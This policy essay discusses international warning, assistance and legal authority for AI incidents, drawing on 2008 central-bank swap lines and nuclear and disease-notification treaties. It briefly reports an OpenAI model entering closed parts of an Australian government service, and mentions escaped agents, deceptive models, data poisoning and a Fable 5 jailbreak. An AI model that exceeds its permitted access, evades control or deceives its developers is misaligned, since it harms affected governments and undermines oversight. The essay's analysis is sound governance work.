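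Both AI laws mainly cover reports from a developer to its own regulator. A report to Brussels can help all 27 EU members, but neither law obliges the authority that receives a report to warn a foreign government. This gap matters because AI incidents already affect foreign governments. In June 2026, during an internal exercise at OpenAI, one of the company's models entered parts of an Australian government health-statistics service that were closed to the public. EconoTimes also reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records, but it does not report who told the Australian government, or when.

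### Eight criteria and ten incidents

An escalation threshold is the agreed condition at which a national incident must be reported to other states. Gomez and her colleagues drafted one from considerations that recur in existing rules. Somebody who assesses an incident works through eight criteria in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident, and how certain is that?
2. Do existing rules exclude this kind of incident, such as a military one?
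3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone take a model's weights, or has the developer lost control?
4. Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? If so, they count as one.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
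7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness other developers or countries share?

There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate a response. "Alert" means that they should share information or offer support. "Discard" means that no international response is needed. A yes to the third question leads straight to escalation, even if nobody has been harmed yet. Otherwise, an incident normally has to be both severe and hard to contain within one country to be escalated.

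The team then tried the criteria on ten incidents:

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored cyber-espionage with AI help; mass production of sexualised deepfakes; psychological harm to chatbot users; influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence; poisoned data in a system of several AI models |
| Alert | Exposed database on a platform for AI agents; misaligned behaviour by an autonomous agent |
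| Discard | Alleged terror plot with the poison ricin; military targeting with AI; a credible warning sign that nobody passed on |

The framework worked best on sudden, serious incidents where AI's role was clear. The espionage case triggered escalation immediately. The exposed database had caused little harm, but it met the near-miss criterion because an attacker could have done severe damage.

The scale worked poorly for harm that builds up slowly. The team escalated the Grok deepfakes only after grouping the images together. Under the team's numerical definitions, neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any category. Each case scored level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way of adding these up, so both escalations depended partly on the team's judgement that the overall harm was severe.

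The discarded cases show other limits. The team rejected the ricin plot even though AI help with a chemical weapon triggers immediate escalation, so it presumably found too little evidence that AI had contributed. In a real emergency, that evidence may arrive only after the decision. The team dropped the military case at the second question because existing rules exclude military AI. Yet a malfunctioning military system is one of the incidents that another country is most likely to mistake for an attack.

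This is a useful but small first trial. The same team designed and applied the criteria, and it chose incidents that were already well documented. Ten such cases are weak evidence of how often the framework would raise false alarms in ordinary use. A stronger test would be to give officials in different countries several hundred raw reports, most of them harmless, and see whether they reach the same decisions.

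Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A threshold based on harm would trigger a warning every week, and officials would soon ignore the warnings. Gomez and her colleagues suggest watching for unusual changes in the rate instead, as banks do with fraud losses. Governments would then have a signal more like the basis in 2008, which was informative because everyone knew its normal level. But developers would first have to count the same things, and OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure overlapping problems under different definitions.

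### Why proof of harm comes too late

Under California's law, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to actual harm, such as a death or an injury. The developer that discovers the theft is unlikely to see that harm. Consider how this might play out:

- **Day 0:** A thief copies the weights of a frontier model.
- **Day 1:** The developer discovers the theft.
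- **Day 14:** Criminals in another country use the model to shut down a hospital, and a patient dies.
- **Day 20:** Investigators trace the attack to the stolen model and tell the developer.
- **Day 35:** California's 15-day deadline expires.

The developer may report sooner, and must do so within 24 hours if more deaths are imminent. But even the 24-hour duty begins almost three weeks after the theft. The EU code would require the first report by day 6. The third criterion of Gomez and her colleagues would trigger the warning on day 1, when other governments could still look for copies on their territory and hospitals could still prepare.

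Early triggers have a drawback too. If a developer suspects 20 thefts a year and only one is real, a rule that covers every suspicion produces 19 false alarms. Gomez and her colleagues therefore reserve immediate escalation for cases that meet three conditions: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. California's law has one trigger of this kind, the rule on models that deceive their developers.

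### Nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks

States have already accepted duties to warn one another before harm is certain. After the explosion at Chornobyl in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. That September, states adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) along with the Assistance Convention described earlier.

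Disease outbreaks led to a similar reform. China had its first cases of SARS, a deadly lung infection, in November 2002 but did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003. Two years later, WHO members adopted the current *International Health Regulations* (2005).

| | Nuclear convention | Health regulations | US–China AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An actual or likely release of radiation that may cross a border and matter for another state's safety | Any event that may be an international health emergency | Undefined |
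| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after the national assessment | Undefined |
| Who receives the warning | States that may be affected, and the IAEA | WHO | The other government, office unknown |
| Contact point | Open at all times | Open at all times | Undefined |
| Afterwards | Send further information and answer requests for consultation | Keep sending information and give a first reply to WHO's questions within 24 hours | Undefined |

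The trigger for warning other states of a nuclear accident is simple because radiation is easy to measure and the main sources are known. A government has to warn them once a significant release across a border is possible, even if no one abroad has fallen ill.

The health regulations suit AI incidents better, because new diseases, like new AI failures, are hard to define in advance. They combine a short list of diseases with a flexible test. Countries must give a warning after a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from the wild virus or a new type of human influenza. For any other event, they must give one if officials answer yes to at least two of four questions: is it serious, is it unusual, could it spread abroad, and might other countries restrict travel or trade because of it? Gomez and her colleagues modelled their immediate triggers on the short list.

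The four questions would work quite well for the software attack. A break-in at two hospitals by an AI system using an unknown flaw is both serious and unusual, so the government would have to warn other states before it knew how many countries were affected.

States may not obey these duties. On December 31, 2019, WHO's China office learned of the outbreak that became the COVID-19 pandemic from a notice on the Wuhan health authority's website. The regulations allow for this by letting WHO use information from other sources and ask the government concerned to confirm it. Such a request is harder to ignore than a general duty to report. The US–China channel has no third party that could do the same.

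### Would states report their own incidents?

States often have good reasons to keep quiet about an AI incident. A warning may reveal how capable a secret model is or where a developer's security is weak. It may also invite punishment. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, other countries banned flights from southern Africa within days, even though the International Health Regulations are meant to encourage such reports.

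China could expect something similar. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, and Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If China admitted that one of its models had escaped, it would strengthen the American case for restrictions.

Hiding an incident can be costly too, however. The other country may discover the intrusion and take it for a deliberate attack. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, has published this warning about cyber incidents, and a Chinese scholar quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue* is worried about malfunctions for the same reason. A government that thinks only of its own interests should report an incident when:

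cost of reporting < chance that others find out × cost of being caught hiding it

Suppose a government would suffer 10 points of political damage if it reported an incident and 40 if it were caught hiding it. It should report only if the chance of discovery is above 25%. If routine contact reduces the damage from reporting to 4 points, the threshold falls to 10%. A government that sees a 15% chance of discovery would hide the incident in the first case and report it in the second.

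Regular contact could make it easier for states to warn each other. Officials who speak every week can mention a minor problem without causing a diplomatic event, and a false alarm is less embarrassing among people who have had a few. They can also agree beforehand on what "loss of control" means. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for Washington and Beijing to develop a habit of talking. The Chinese scholar considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic, but recommends shared terms, joint exercises and ways to communicate about incidents. The two governments don't have to like each other to do this. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman, a participant, describes their dialogue as based on mutual interest, without mutual trust.

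In 2008, regular contact helped central banks agree on a joint interest rate cut within days. But Irish officials were also in regular contact with the ECB, and they still announced their bank guarantee without warning it because they feared leaks. A government dealing with an escaped AI model would have the same fear, since the news could cause panic or help criminals find copies of the model. An alert channel would need strict rules on who may see a warning and what they may do with it.

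Contact between states also does little to reveal incidents that a state is determined to hide, such as the failure of a secret military system or an attack it launched on purpose. The chance of discovery matters more in these cases. Swedish detectors revealed the Chornobyl accident in 1986 by picking up its radiation, but runaway AI agents may leave few signs that anyone can trace to a country. Security companies, victims and protected whistleblowers would have to reveal such incidents instead.

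## Who was helped, who was refused, and who would be helped with AI

A warning can alert a state to a problem, but whether another state then helps depends largely on what the helper expects to gain. The third premise is that the helper does gain. The Federal Reserve's choices in 2008 are a useful test because it did not help everyone. Das (2025), in *Federal Reserve Currency Swaps*, counts 14 central banks that received a swap line and at least seven that the Fed refused, and finds the Fed's criteria unclear.

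Most of the 14 swap lines caused little argument. On October 28, 2008, the Fed's policy committee approved a $15 billion line for New Zealand without discussion. At the same meeting, it argued at length over lines of $30 billion each for Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore.

### Four emerging economies

The Federal Reserve's transcript *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on October 28-29, 2008* (2008) records Nathan Sheets presenting the staff's case for swap lines with Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore. The first three each had an annual output of around $1 trillion, and Singapore was a major financial centre, so trouble in any of them could reach the United States. All four had followed sound policies, which suggested that their difficulties came from the panic abroad. A swap line would probably help because they lacked dollars or might soon.

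Richard Fisher of the Dallas Fed, who had negotiated trade deals with all four countries, called Brazil "the dodgiest of the lot" but still supported it.

| Country | Main arguments in the committee | Most it ever owed |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Very close economic ties, national security | $3.2 billion |
| Brazil | 40% of Latin America's output south of the Yucatán | Nothing |
| South Korea | Large economy, growing shortage of dollars | Just over $16 billion |
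| Singapore | Financial centre, unlikely ever to go to the IMF | Nothing |

The Fed expected dollar shortages abroad to hurt the United States through the bond market. If South Korea's banks ran short of dollars, its central bank could raise some by selling American securities from its reserves. Central banks held many bonds issued by the agencies that finance American mortgages, and investors were already demanding higher interest on those bonds. Donald Kohn, the Fed's vice chairman, warned that large forced sales would hurt the American mortgage market. Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York Fed, said the United States had no obligation to help these countries but did have an interest in doing so.

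Gary Stern of the Minneapolis Fed was not convinced. He argued that the market was short of US Treasury bonds, so sales from foreign reserves might even be useful. He asked "what are reserves for" if countries didn't use them at a time like this. Geithner admitted that a larger supply of Treasury bonds would be welcome in some sense. Kohn's point about mortgage bonds is the better answer to Stern, since those were not in short supply.

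Charles Evans of the Chicago Fed asked how the Fed could lose money. Sheets replied that three unlikely things would have to happen: the local banks default, their central bank refuses to cover the loss, and the currency that the Fed holds as security falls sharply. He spoke of multiplying three very small possibilities, but they are not independent. If each had a 5% chance and they were unrelated, all three would happen about once in 8,000 cases (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). But a country whose banks are defaulting will probably see its currency fall too. If the second and third each have a 30% chance once the first has happened, all three would happen about once in 220 cases (0.05 × 0.3 × 0.3). Even then, the Fed could seize the country's other assets in New York, and it released no more than $5 billion at a time.

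Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed noticed a gap in this protection, because a country that planned to default could withdraw those assets first. He and Jeffrey Lacker of the Richmond Fed suggested lending against the Treasury bonds themselves. Rosengren thought this would also spare the Fed from picking favourites, because any country with enough bonds could borrow. Kohn feared that requiring the bonds as collateral would suggest a lack of confidence in the recipients, and Fisher thought it would insult Mexico. Ben Bernanke, the chairman, pointed out that the Fed would have to renegotiate everything, and he hoped to announce the lines the next day alongside the IMF's new loans. These concerns about offence and timing helped to defeat an arrangement that would have been safer and more general.

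The committee worried more about further requests than about losses. The Treasury and the State Department had both warned that other countries would "pile on". Sheets said the Fed had done everything it could to discourage them. Charles Plosser of the Philadelphia Fed saw "a very slippery slope" and disliked asking the State Department which countries could borrow. Bernanke had spoken to the secretaries of both departments, who agreed that these were the right four countries and that the Fed should probably stop there.

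All ten voting members approved the lines, though Plosser and Stern did so reluctantly. Adding a fifth country would have required the full committee's approval, and no fifth country ever received a line.

The four countries used few of the dollars. The largest amounts South Korea and Mexico owed at any time add up to less than $20 billion of the $120 billion available. Guillermo Ortiz, the governor of Mexico's central bank, had told the Fed that his own reserves would be his first, second and third lines of defence. The Fed had insured American markets against trouble in four large economies at very little cost. The value of that insurance is less clear, because good evidence that the lines calmed markets exists only for South Korea.

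### What predicted a line

Officials do not always give their real reasons, and these officials knew they might have to defend their choices. Lacker asked what Bernanke should say if Congress wanted to know the criteria. Political scientists and economists have therefore looked for patterns in the choices themselves.

*The Politics of Rescuing the World's Financial System* (Broz, 2014) compared up to 149 countries, counting the euro area as one. Its main variable was the share of American banks' foreign claims held on each country at the end of 2007, which ranged from zero to the euro area's 24%. This exposure predicted which countries received swap lines better than any other variable Broz tried, and its effect remained after he controlled for the size of the economy, inflation, foreign reserves and the local shortage of dollars. He estimated that a country where American banks had $1 billion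 at stake had a 13% chance of receiving a line, compared with 57% for a country where they had $41 billion at stake.

Trade with the United States made no significant difference, but low inflation did, which supports the Fed's claim that it looked for sound policies. An earlier study by Aizenman and Pasricha, of a smaller group of emerging economies, found the same pattern for bank exposure and trade.

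Broz's results are suggestive but limited. The 13% and 57% come from a version of the analysis with only 33 countries, because few countries report their banks' dollar positions. Many countries in the larger sample may never have asked for a line, so the study cannot separate the Fed's choices from countries' decisions to apply. American banks also tend to lend to large, rich countries with open markets, so an official who ignored those banks' interests and chose the main financial centres would have ended up with a similar list.

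In *Drawing the line*, Sahasrabuddhe (2019) names seven countries that asked for a swap line and were refused: Chile, the Dominican Republic, Iceland, India, Indonesia, Peru and Turkey. There may have been others. In her account, the Fed preferred countries that let money move freely across their borders. Among emerging economies, it also favoured those that were gaining influence in international economic bodies and did not challenge American leadership of them. In her statistical test of 129 countries, the chance of getting a line is about 3% for a country that tightly restricts the movement of money and about 20% for a fully open one.

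This would explain why Brazil received a line and India did not. American banks had more at stake in India, but Brazil's economy was far more open. Brazil also had a leading role in the G20, a group of large economies whose leaders were about to meet to discuss the crisis. *Why Did the US Federal Reserve Unprecedentedly Offer Swap Lines* likewise argues that the United States needed stronger ties with the G20's emerging economies then.

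The political explanation doesn't easily explain several other cases. Chile was refused despite its fully open economy, and India, Indonesia and Turkey were refused despite belonging to the G20. Mexico got a line without gaining much new influence. Sahasrabuddhe can account for most of this by requiring both openness and influence, and by pointing to Mexico's long alliance with the United States. But there were only four acceptances and a handful of refusals, and a theory with several conditions can fit almost any list that short.

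On either account, the Fed helped the countries that mattered most to American interests. That did not make the lines popular at home, because a loan can benefit the lender's country as a whole while many of its voters see only money going to foreigners. In July 2012 the House of Representatives voted 327 to 98 for a bill that would have opened the Fed's dealings with foreign central banks to audit, but the Senate's leaders blocked it. Broz found that Democrats who relied more on large banks for campaign money were less likely to support the bill.

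### Iceland

Iceland had about 300,000 people in 2008 and three international banks that were far too large for it. In the spring its central bank began to look for foreign currency. Mervyn King of the Bank of England refused a swap line in April and offered to help Iceland find ways to shrink its banks. In May the central banks of Denmark, Norway and Sweden agreed to lend up to €500 million each, and the Icelandic government promised reforms in return.

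Iceland also asked the Fed for a line of $1 billion to $2 billion, and approached the ECB at the same time. Sheets told the committee why the Fed's staff had advised against the line. The sum was large for Iceland, at 5–10% of its annual output, but small compared with its banks' liabilities of about $170 billion. If creditors holding 5% of that debt had wanted their money back, the banks would have needed $8.5 billion, more than four times the most Iceland had requested. Sheets thought such a line would be "very little ammunition" against a loss of confidence.

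Iceland's central bank could not have covered the losses on a much larger line. In a swap, the recipient central bank bears the loss if a local bank fails, and Iceland's banks had debts of more than eight times the country's output. The Icelandic currency would also have been poor security, because it was likely to collapse along with the banks. The Fed left Iceland out when it opened lines with Denmark, Norway and Sweden on September 24.

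The banks failed two weeks later. Iceland's parliament passed an emergency law on October 6, and by October 9 the state had taken control of all three. One of them, Landsbanki, held the savings of about 300,000 people in Britain in online accounts called Icesave. The Icelandic government kept deposits in Iceland available, but British savers could not withdraw theirs. On October 8 Britain used a 2001 anti-terrorism law to freeze Landsbanki's assets in the United Kingdom. It then compensated the savers itself.

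The IMF was the only option left. On November 19 it approved a $2.1 billion loan with strict conditions, and the Nordic countries and others promised more. Iceland also restricted the movement of money out of the country and kept most of those controls until 2017.

Britain refused Iceland a swap line in April, then spent billions of pounds compensating Icesave's customers in the autumn, so refusing did not spare it the harm. But a line would probably have done little except give the banks more time. In late May, about two weeks after the Nordic agreement, Landsbanki also opened Icesave in the Netherlands, so a later collapse might have caught even more foreign savers.

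King's refusal was therefore reasonable. The mistake was having no agreement on how to close the banks and who would repay the savers. A state that is too weak to be lent money safely may still need its neighbours' help to shut something down.

### The Fed's criteria applied to AI

The developer of a restricted frontier model decides first whom to help, although its government can intervene, as the US government did in June 2026 when it made Anthropic withdraw two models. Their interests differ. The developer can win customers by helping and may take the blame if a recipient misuses the model. Its government also has to think about allies, rivals and the security of its own networks.

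A proper test of the third premise would repeat Broz's study for AI. It would list every foreign government, company and bank that asked for access to a restricted model in 2026, and record who decided each request, on what terms and why. That record could show whether access went to military allies, to the developers' best customers or to the countries in most danger. Without it, the premise rests on lenders' incentives, which are weaker evidence than their actual decisions.

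In some cases the lender clearly gains. Britain's AI Security Institute tests American developers' models by agreement with them, so the developers get skilled outside testing in return for access. But few governments have testers good enough to offer this, so a system that relied on such exchanges would mainly help states that already have the most AI expertise.

The Fed's criterion of economic size would also be less useful for AI incidents. It made sense in 2008 because a bank failure in a trillion-dollar economy does more damage abroad than one in a small economy, but software attacks and runaway agents can spread from small countries too. The Fed refused Iceland a swap line partly because its economy was too small, but the country's cheap electricity has attracted data centres. If runaway agents rented servers there, every other country would have an interest in Iceland's ability to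 find them and switch them off.

Sound policy is an even less reliable guide to whom to help. The Fed could exclude badly run countries and accept the damage from their failure. In the software attack, the attackers may use the hospitals with the worst defences to reach everybody else. The lender would then gain most by helping a country that had prepared badly, but that country is also the most likely to leak a secret patch or lose the password to a restricted model.

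The Fed's third criterion, whether help would make a difference, also applies well to AI incidents. Access to a model that finds flaws is of little use to a government without engineers who can repair them. A team of experts or a finished patch would help such a government more.

### Helping a rival

None of the 14 central banks that received swap lines belonged to a rival of the United States, so the record of 2008 cannot show whether self-interest would have led the Fed to help one. Dollars were also safer to share than AI help would be. A recipient could divert them because money is fungible, as Randall Kroszner, a Fed governor, pointed out. It could use the Fed's dollars for its banks and spend its own reserves on propping up its currency. But it could not learn from the dollars how to make more of them, or use them to break into American computers.

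With AI, the lender has to subtract that risk from what it gains:

net gain = harm avoided at home − (chance of misuse × harm from misuse) − cost of helping

Suppose an attack on another country's hospitals is likely to spread to the lender. Giving that country access to a restricted model would save the lender $2 billion in expected damage, and a patch would save it $1.5 billion. If the recipient used what it learned against the lender, the damage would be $20 billion. All these numbers are invented, and the direct cost of helping is small enough to ignore.

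| Help | Recipient | Harm avoided | Expected harm from misuse | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Ally | $2 billion | 1% × $20 billion = $0.2 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Model access | Rival | $2 billion | 15% × $20 billion = $3 billion | −$1 billion |
| Patch | Rival | $1.5 billion | 2% × $20 billion = $0.4 billion | $1.1 billion |

In this example, the lender should send its rival the patch but refuse it access to the model. It can be in a lender's interest to help a rival, as long as the help teaches the rival little that it could use in an attack. Access to the most capable model would usually fail this test, but a list of infected servers or a request to shut down a rented machine might pass, and the planned US–China channel could carry either.

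Rivals also care about how they fare relative to each other. If an incident costs the United States $2 billion and China $10 billion, some American officials may see an advantage in letting it continue. The Fed had little reason to think this way about South Korea or Mexico. Officials also have less reason to do so when an incident threatens to spread without limit, because nobody can be sure of losing less than a rival. But in the first hours they may not know whether an incident is of this kind.

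### When the other state may be to blame

In 2008 the Fed based its choices about whom to help much more on the danger to the United States than on blame, and it lent to countries that had helped to cause their own trouble. Geithner told the committee that the Europeans had let their banks grow very large, with big mismatches between currencies and no plan for finding dollars in a crisis. Sheets and colleagues agree that many rich countries had supervised their banks badly, and they describe the four emerging economies as closer to innocent bystanders. The ECB, the Bank of England and the Swiss National Bank could draw without limit, while the four emerging economies had to ask permission for every $5 billion.

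The same logic applies to an accident with AI. If agents escape from a laboratory in one country, that country's government can get the developer's logs, the agents' instructions and the names of the companies that rented them servers. Other governments need this information more than that government needs their help. Punishing it by refusing to work with it would mostly hurt the agents' next victims.

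A deliberate attack is different because a government that launched one might ask for help just to learn which flaws the defenders had found and how they had traced the attack. Investigators may need days to tell an attack from an accident, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, so states would often have to decide whether to help before they knew whom they were helping.

Defenders who don't know whether another government started an attack can partly deal with this by choosing help that is safe either way. If the other government switches off servers that are attacking hospitals, the defenders gain whether or not it started the attack. They can keep their detection methods secret until they know more. This is slower than full cooperation between allies, and it may fail if the two sides need to compare evidence to find the remaining copies of the AI.

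### Would the promise of help make states careless?

Moral hazard affects central banks as well as commercial banks. A central bank that expects a swap line has less reason to build up reserves or to stop its banks from relying on dollar debt. Some members of the Fed's committee raised this concern in December 2007, before the first lines opened.

Sheets and colleagues reply that the extra percentage point on the loans kept moral hazard in check. Awrey, in *Brother, Can You Spare a Dollar?*, argues that the lines neither restrain moral hazard nor amount to truly credible promises. Awrey has the better argument about preventing the next crisis, because banks take on their dollar debts years before a crisis, when an extra point on an emergency loan is unlikely to affect their decision much.

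Refusing help has side effects. Broz notes that countries outside the Fed's circle continued to build up large dollar reserves after the crisis, and that several Asian countries expanded a fund of their own. Critics of rescues want this kind of prudence, but it is expensive, and countries often pay for it by holding down spending at home. In AI, a country without access to restricted models may turn to open-weight ones or pay to develop its own. That would make the country less dependent, but it would also make powerful models more widely available, which could increase the danger that the restrictions were meant to avoid.

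Charging a high price for help would work badly in an AI emergency. In 2008, the high price of swap-line dollars led banks to return to private lenders once those lenders were willing to lend again. A hospital under attack has no such alternative, and a government that expects a large bill may delay asking for help while the attack spreads.

Attaching conditions to help is more promising. Suppose a state can spend $100 million on better defences to cut the chance of a disaster from 10% to 5%. The disaster would cost it $3 billion without foreign help and $1 billion with it.

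| Promise of help | Expected cost if it spends | Expected cost if it does not | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $250 million | $300 million | Spend |
| Unconditional | $150 million | $100 million | Do not spend |
| Only for states that spent | $150 million | $300 million | Spend |

Unconditional help leads a state to neglect its defences, because its partners would bear most of the loss that those defences prevent. Help that is conditional on preparation gives the state a reason to prepare, and still reduces its losses if a disaster happens anyway. For example, the EU's Cybersecurity Reserve asks applicants from outside the EU to show that they have prepared for attacks.

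But the lender may not keep to the condition. If an attack is spreading from a careless state's hospitals to the lender's own, the lender will want to help whatever it said beforehand, and the careless state can predict this. The threat to withhold help becomes less believable the more that help protects the lender. Iceland's neighbours could refuse larger loans partly because Iceland was small, and Britain still ended up compensating its own savers.

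States could make the condition more believable by applying it to help given before an emergency. A government that neglects its defences could lose early access to new models, which gives the longest head start over attackers, but still receive patches and warnings once an attack begins. That government would lose something valuable, and the state providing the help could impose the loss without harming itself.

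Developers also need an incentive to prevent their agents from escaping, and they have less reason to spend money on prevention if they can rely on foreign governments to clean up afterward. In 2008, the banks that borrowed the dollars paid the interest. Under an equivalent rule for AI, the developer of an escaped model would pay for the cleanup, rather than the states that asked for help.

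## Who has the authority to act

The fourth premise is that when a state would gain by helping another, some person or body has the legal power to help. In 2008 the Federal Reserve could create the dollars, decide who got them and deliver them without asking Congress. With AI, a company usually owns the model, a government may be able to forbid its use, and another company may own the machines it runs on.

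### The Fed's power to lend abroad

The Fed's authority to open swap lines comes from section 14 of the Federal Reserve Act of 1913, which lets its regional banks buy and sell "cable transfers" at home and abroad. A cable transfer was a payment in foreign money sent by telegraph, so the phrase covers foreign currency. It also covers swap lines, because in a swap the Fed buys a foreign currency, such as euros, and agrees to sell it back. The Fed's lawyers reached this conclusion in 1961, and the Fed opened its first swap line, with the Bank of France, a year later.

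The Fed's own policy committee decides whether to open swap lines. On September 16, 2008, the day after Lehman failed, the committee let a small subcommittee approve more, and the Fed announced three new lines two days later. Under the committee's rules, the chairman must keep the Treasury secretary informed and consult him on policy, but the secretary has no veto.

On September 29, 2008, the House of Representatives rejected the government's $700 billion plan to rescue banks. The same day, the Fed more than doubled its swap lines, to $620 billion, without a vote in Congress.

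Critics asked why unelected officials could lend so much to foreigners. In 2009 a congressman asked which foreign banks had received the dollars and challenged the Fed's right to lend them. Bernanke answered that the Fed had long had this authority and that it was not an emergency power. Jeffrey Lacker of the Richmond Fed also objected, voting against renewed swap arrangements in November 2011 because he regarded Fed lending in foreign currencies as fiscal policy, which is normally a matter for Congress.

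The Dodd-Frank Act required the Fed to publish details of its crisis loans by December 1, 2010, and ordered an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. The records include the date, size and interest rate of every draw by a foreign central bank, but not the names of the commercial banks that received the dollars. The act also requires the Fed to name the banks and firms in its ordinary loans and market trades about two years after each transaction. It tightened the rules for the Fed's emergency loans to American firms, and those loans now need the Treasury secretary's approval. It did not change the power the Fed used for the swap lines. The Fed itself began publishing its swap agreements and each central bank's borrowing when it reopened the lines in May 2010.

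The public waited almost three years for a full account of the first draws on the swap lines. That delay did little damage, because the borrowers repaid the loans and the records were complete. Late scrutiny would be riskier for a decision to share a restricted AI model, since nobody can take back what the recipient has learned.

### Three powers over an AI system

Governments need three powers in an AI emergency, and a government can have one of them without the others. If agents have escaped, the power to demand information helps officials locate the copies. The power to restrict a model lets them stop its developer from offering it to more users. The power to order servers switched off lets them shut down copies that are already running.

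| | Demand information | Restrict a model | Order servers switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Some states require incident reports; federal review is officially voluntary | Export controls, on disputed legal grounds | Court warrants |
| European Union | Commission, with fines since August 2026 | Commission, with fines since August 2026 | Left to member states |
| China | Registration and security assessment since August 2023 | Regulators can suspend a public service | Government can restrict networks in an area |
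| United Kingdom | Mostly by agreement | No specific law | Court orders or temporary emergency regulations |

**United States.** Congress has passed no general law on frontier models. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a "voluntary framework" in which developers let the government examine new models before release. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have made such examinations compulsory without a statute. California's reporting law took effect in January 2026. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

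American officials can ask a judge for a warrant to stop a program on somebody else's computer. In April 2021 the FBI used a warrant to delete hackers' tools from hundreds of American computers without first telling the owners. A similar warrant might work against runaway AI agents, but only on machines in the United States.

**European Union.** The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them took effect a year later. Articles 91 and 92 let the Commission demand documents and evaluate a model. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* cites them as an example of access based on published law. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

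That threat gives a company that wants to keep selling in Europe a strong reason to comply. It does little to stop runaway agents, because written requests and fines take weeks or months to work. The Commission also has no power under these articles to send officials into a data centre and turn off a machine.

China's Emergency Response Law divides emergencies into four phases: preparation, monitoring for warning signs, response, and rebuilding. In February 2025, a new national emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a technical committee issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI and sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. An October 2025 update to the Cybersecurity Law added language on monitoring AI risks.

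This is the most developed emergency framework of the four, but Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules still deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems. The guidelines tell companies what to do at each stage but aren't legally binding. The binding rules are the Interim Measures of August 2023, which require companies to register certain public AI services and pass a security assessment before launch. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks these rules. But the measures don't cover a model that a company develops but doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so if agents escaped from an internal test in Shanghai, officials would have to rely on general emergency and cybersecurity law.

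That law allows the State Council, China's cabinet, to approve temporary limits on network traffic in a particular area during a major public security incident. Such limits could isolate runaway agents, but they could also cut off every hospital and shop in the area.

**United Kingdom.** Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. In a severe emergency, ministers could make temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which might include an order to shut down servers. The regulations lapse after 30 days at most, and Parliament must approve them within a week. The government did not use this power even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so its first use against an AI system would be improvised.

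Many other countries have gaps too. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for controlling how deployed AI systems operate. The same was true of arrangements for reporting incidents. The report used public information up to the end of August 2026, so it would have missed any secret emergency plans.

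All of these powers also stop at the border, or depend on a company with something to lose inside the country. If agents are running on a server in Norway, American officials can't use a warrant to shut it down. Norwegian officials need the authority to act on an American request, and ordinary requests for legal assistance between countries often take months. The Fed would not have this problem in the funding run, because it could still lend dollars abroad under section 14.

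### Nineteen days in June 2026

The clearest test of a government's power over a frontier model came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department intervened three days after Fable 5 became available to the public. Anthropic had already given a related model, Mythos 5, to selected organisations so they could repair their software. Mythos 5 had strong hacking abilities, and Fable 5 had stronger safeguards.

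| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models; Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| June 14 | The European Commission and Canada's prime minister respond; security experts ask Washington to lift the order |
| June 17 | News outlets report that Britain will not get an exemption |
| June 26 | About 100 American organisations regain access to Mythos 5 |
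| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the order |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that it did not require a general shutdown. But to avoid one, Anthropic would have had to identify and block every foreign national in every organisation at once, even a single Canadian among 500 users at an American hospital. Instead, it turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers.

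The letter gave no detailed reasons. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read a program and fix its flaws. The company replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. It had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

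### Whether the order was lawful

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule, in a section on foreign military intelligence, that lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security explains that the department had regularly used such private letters to limit exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

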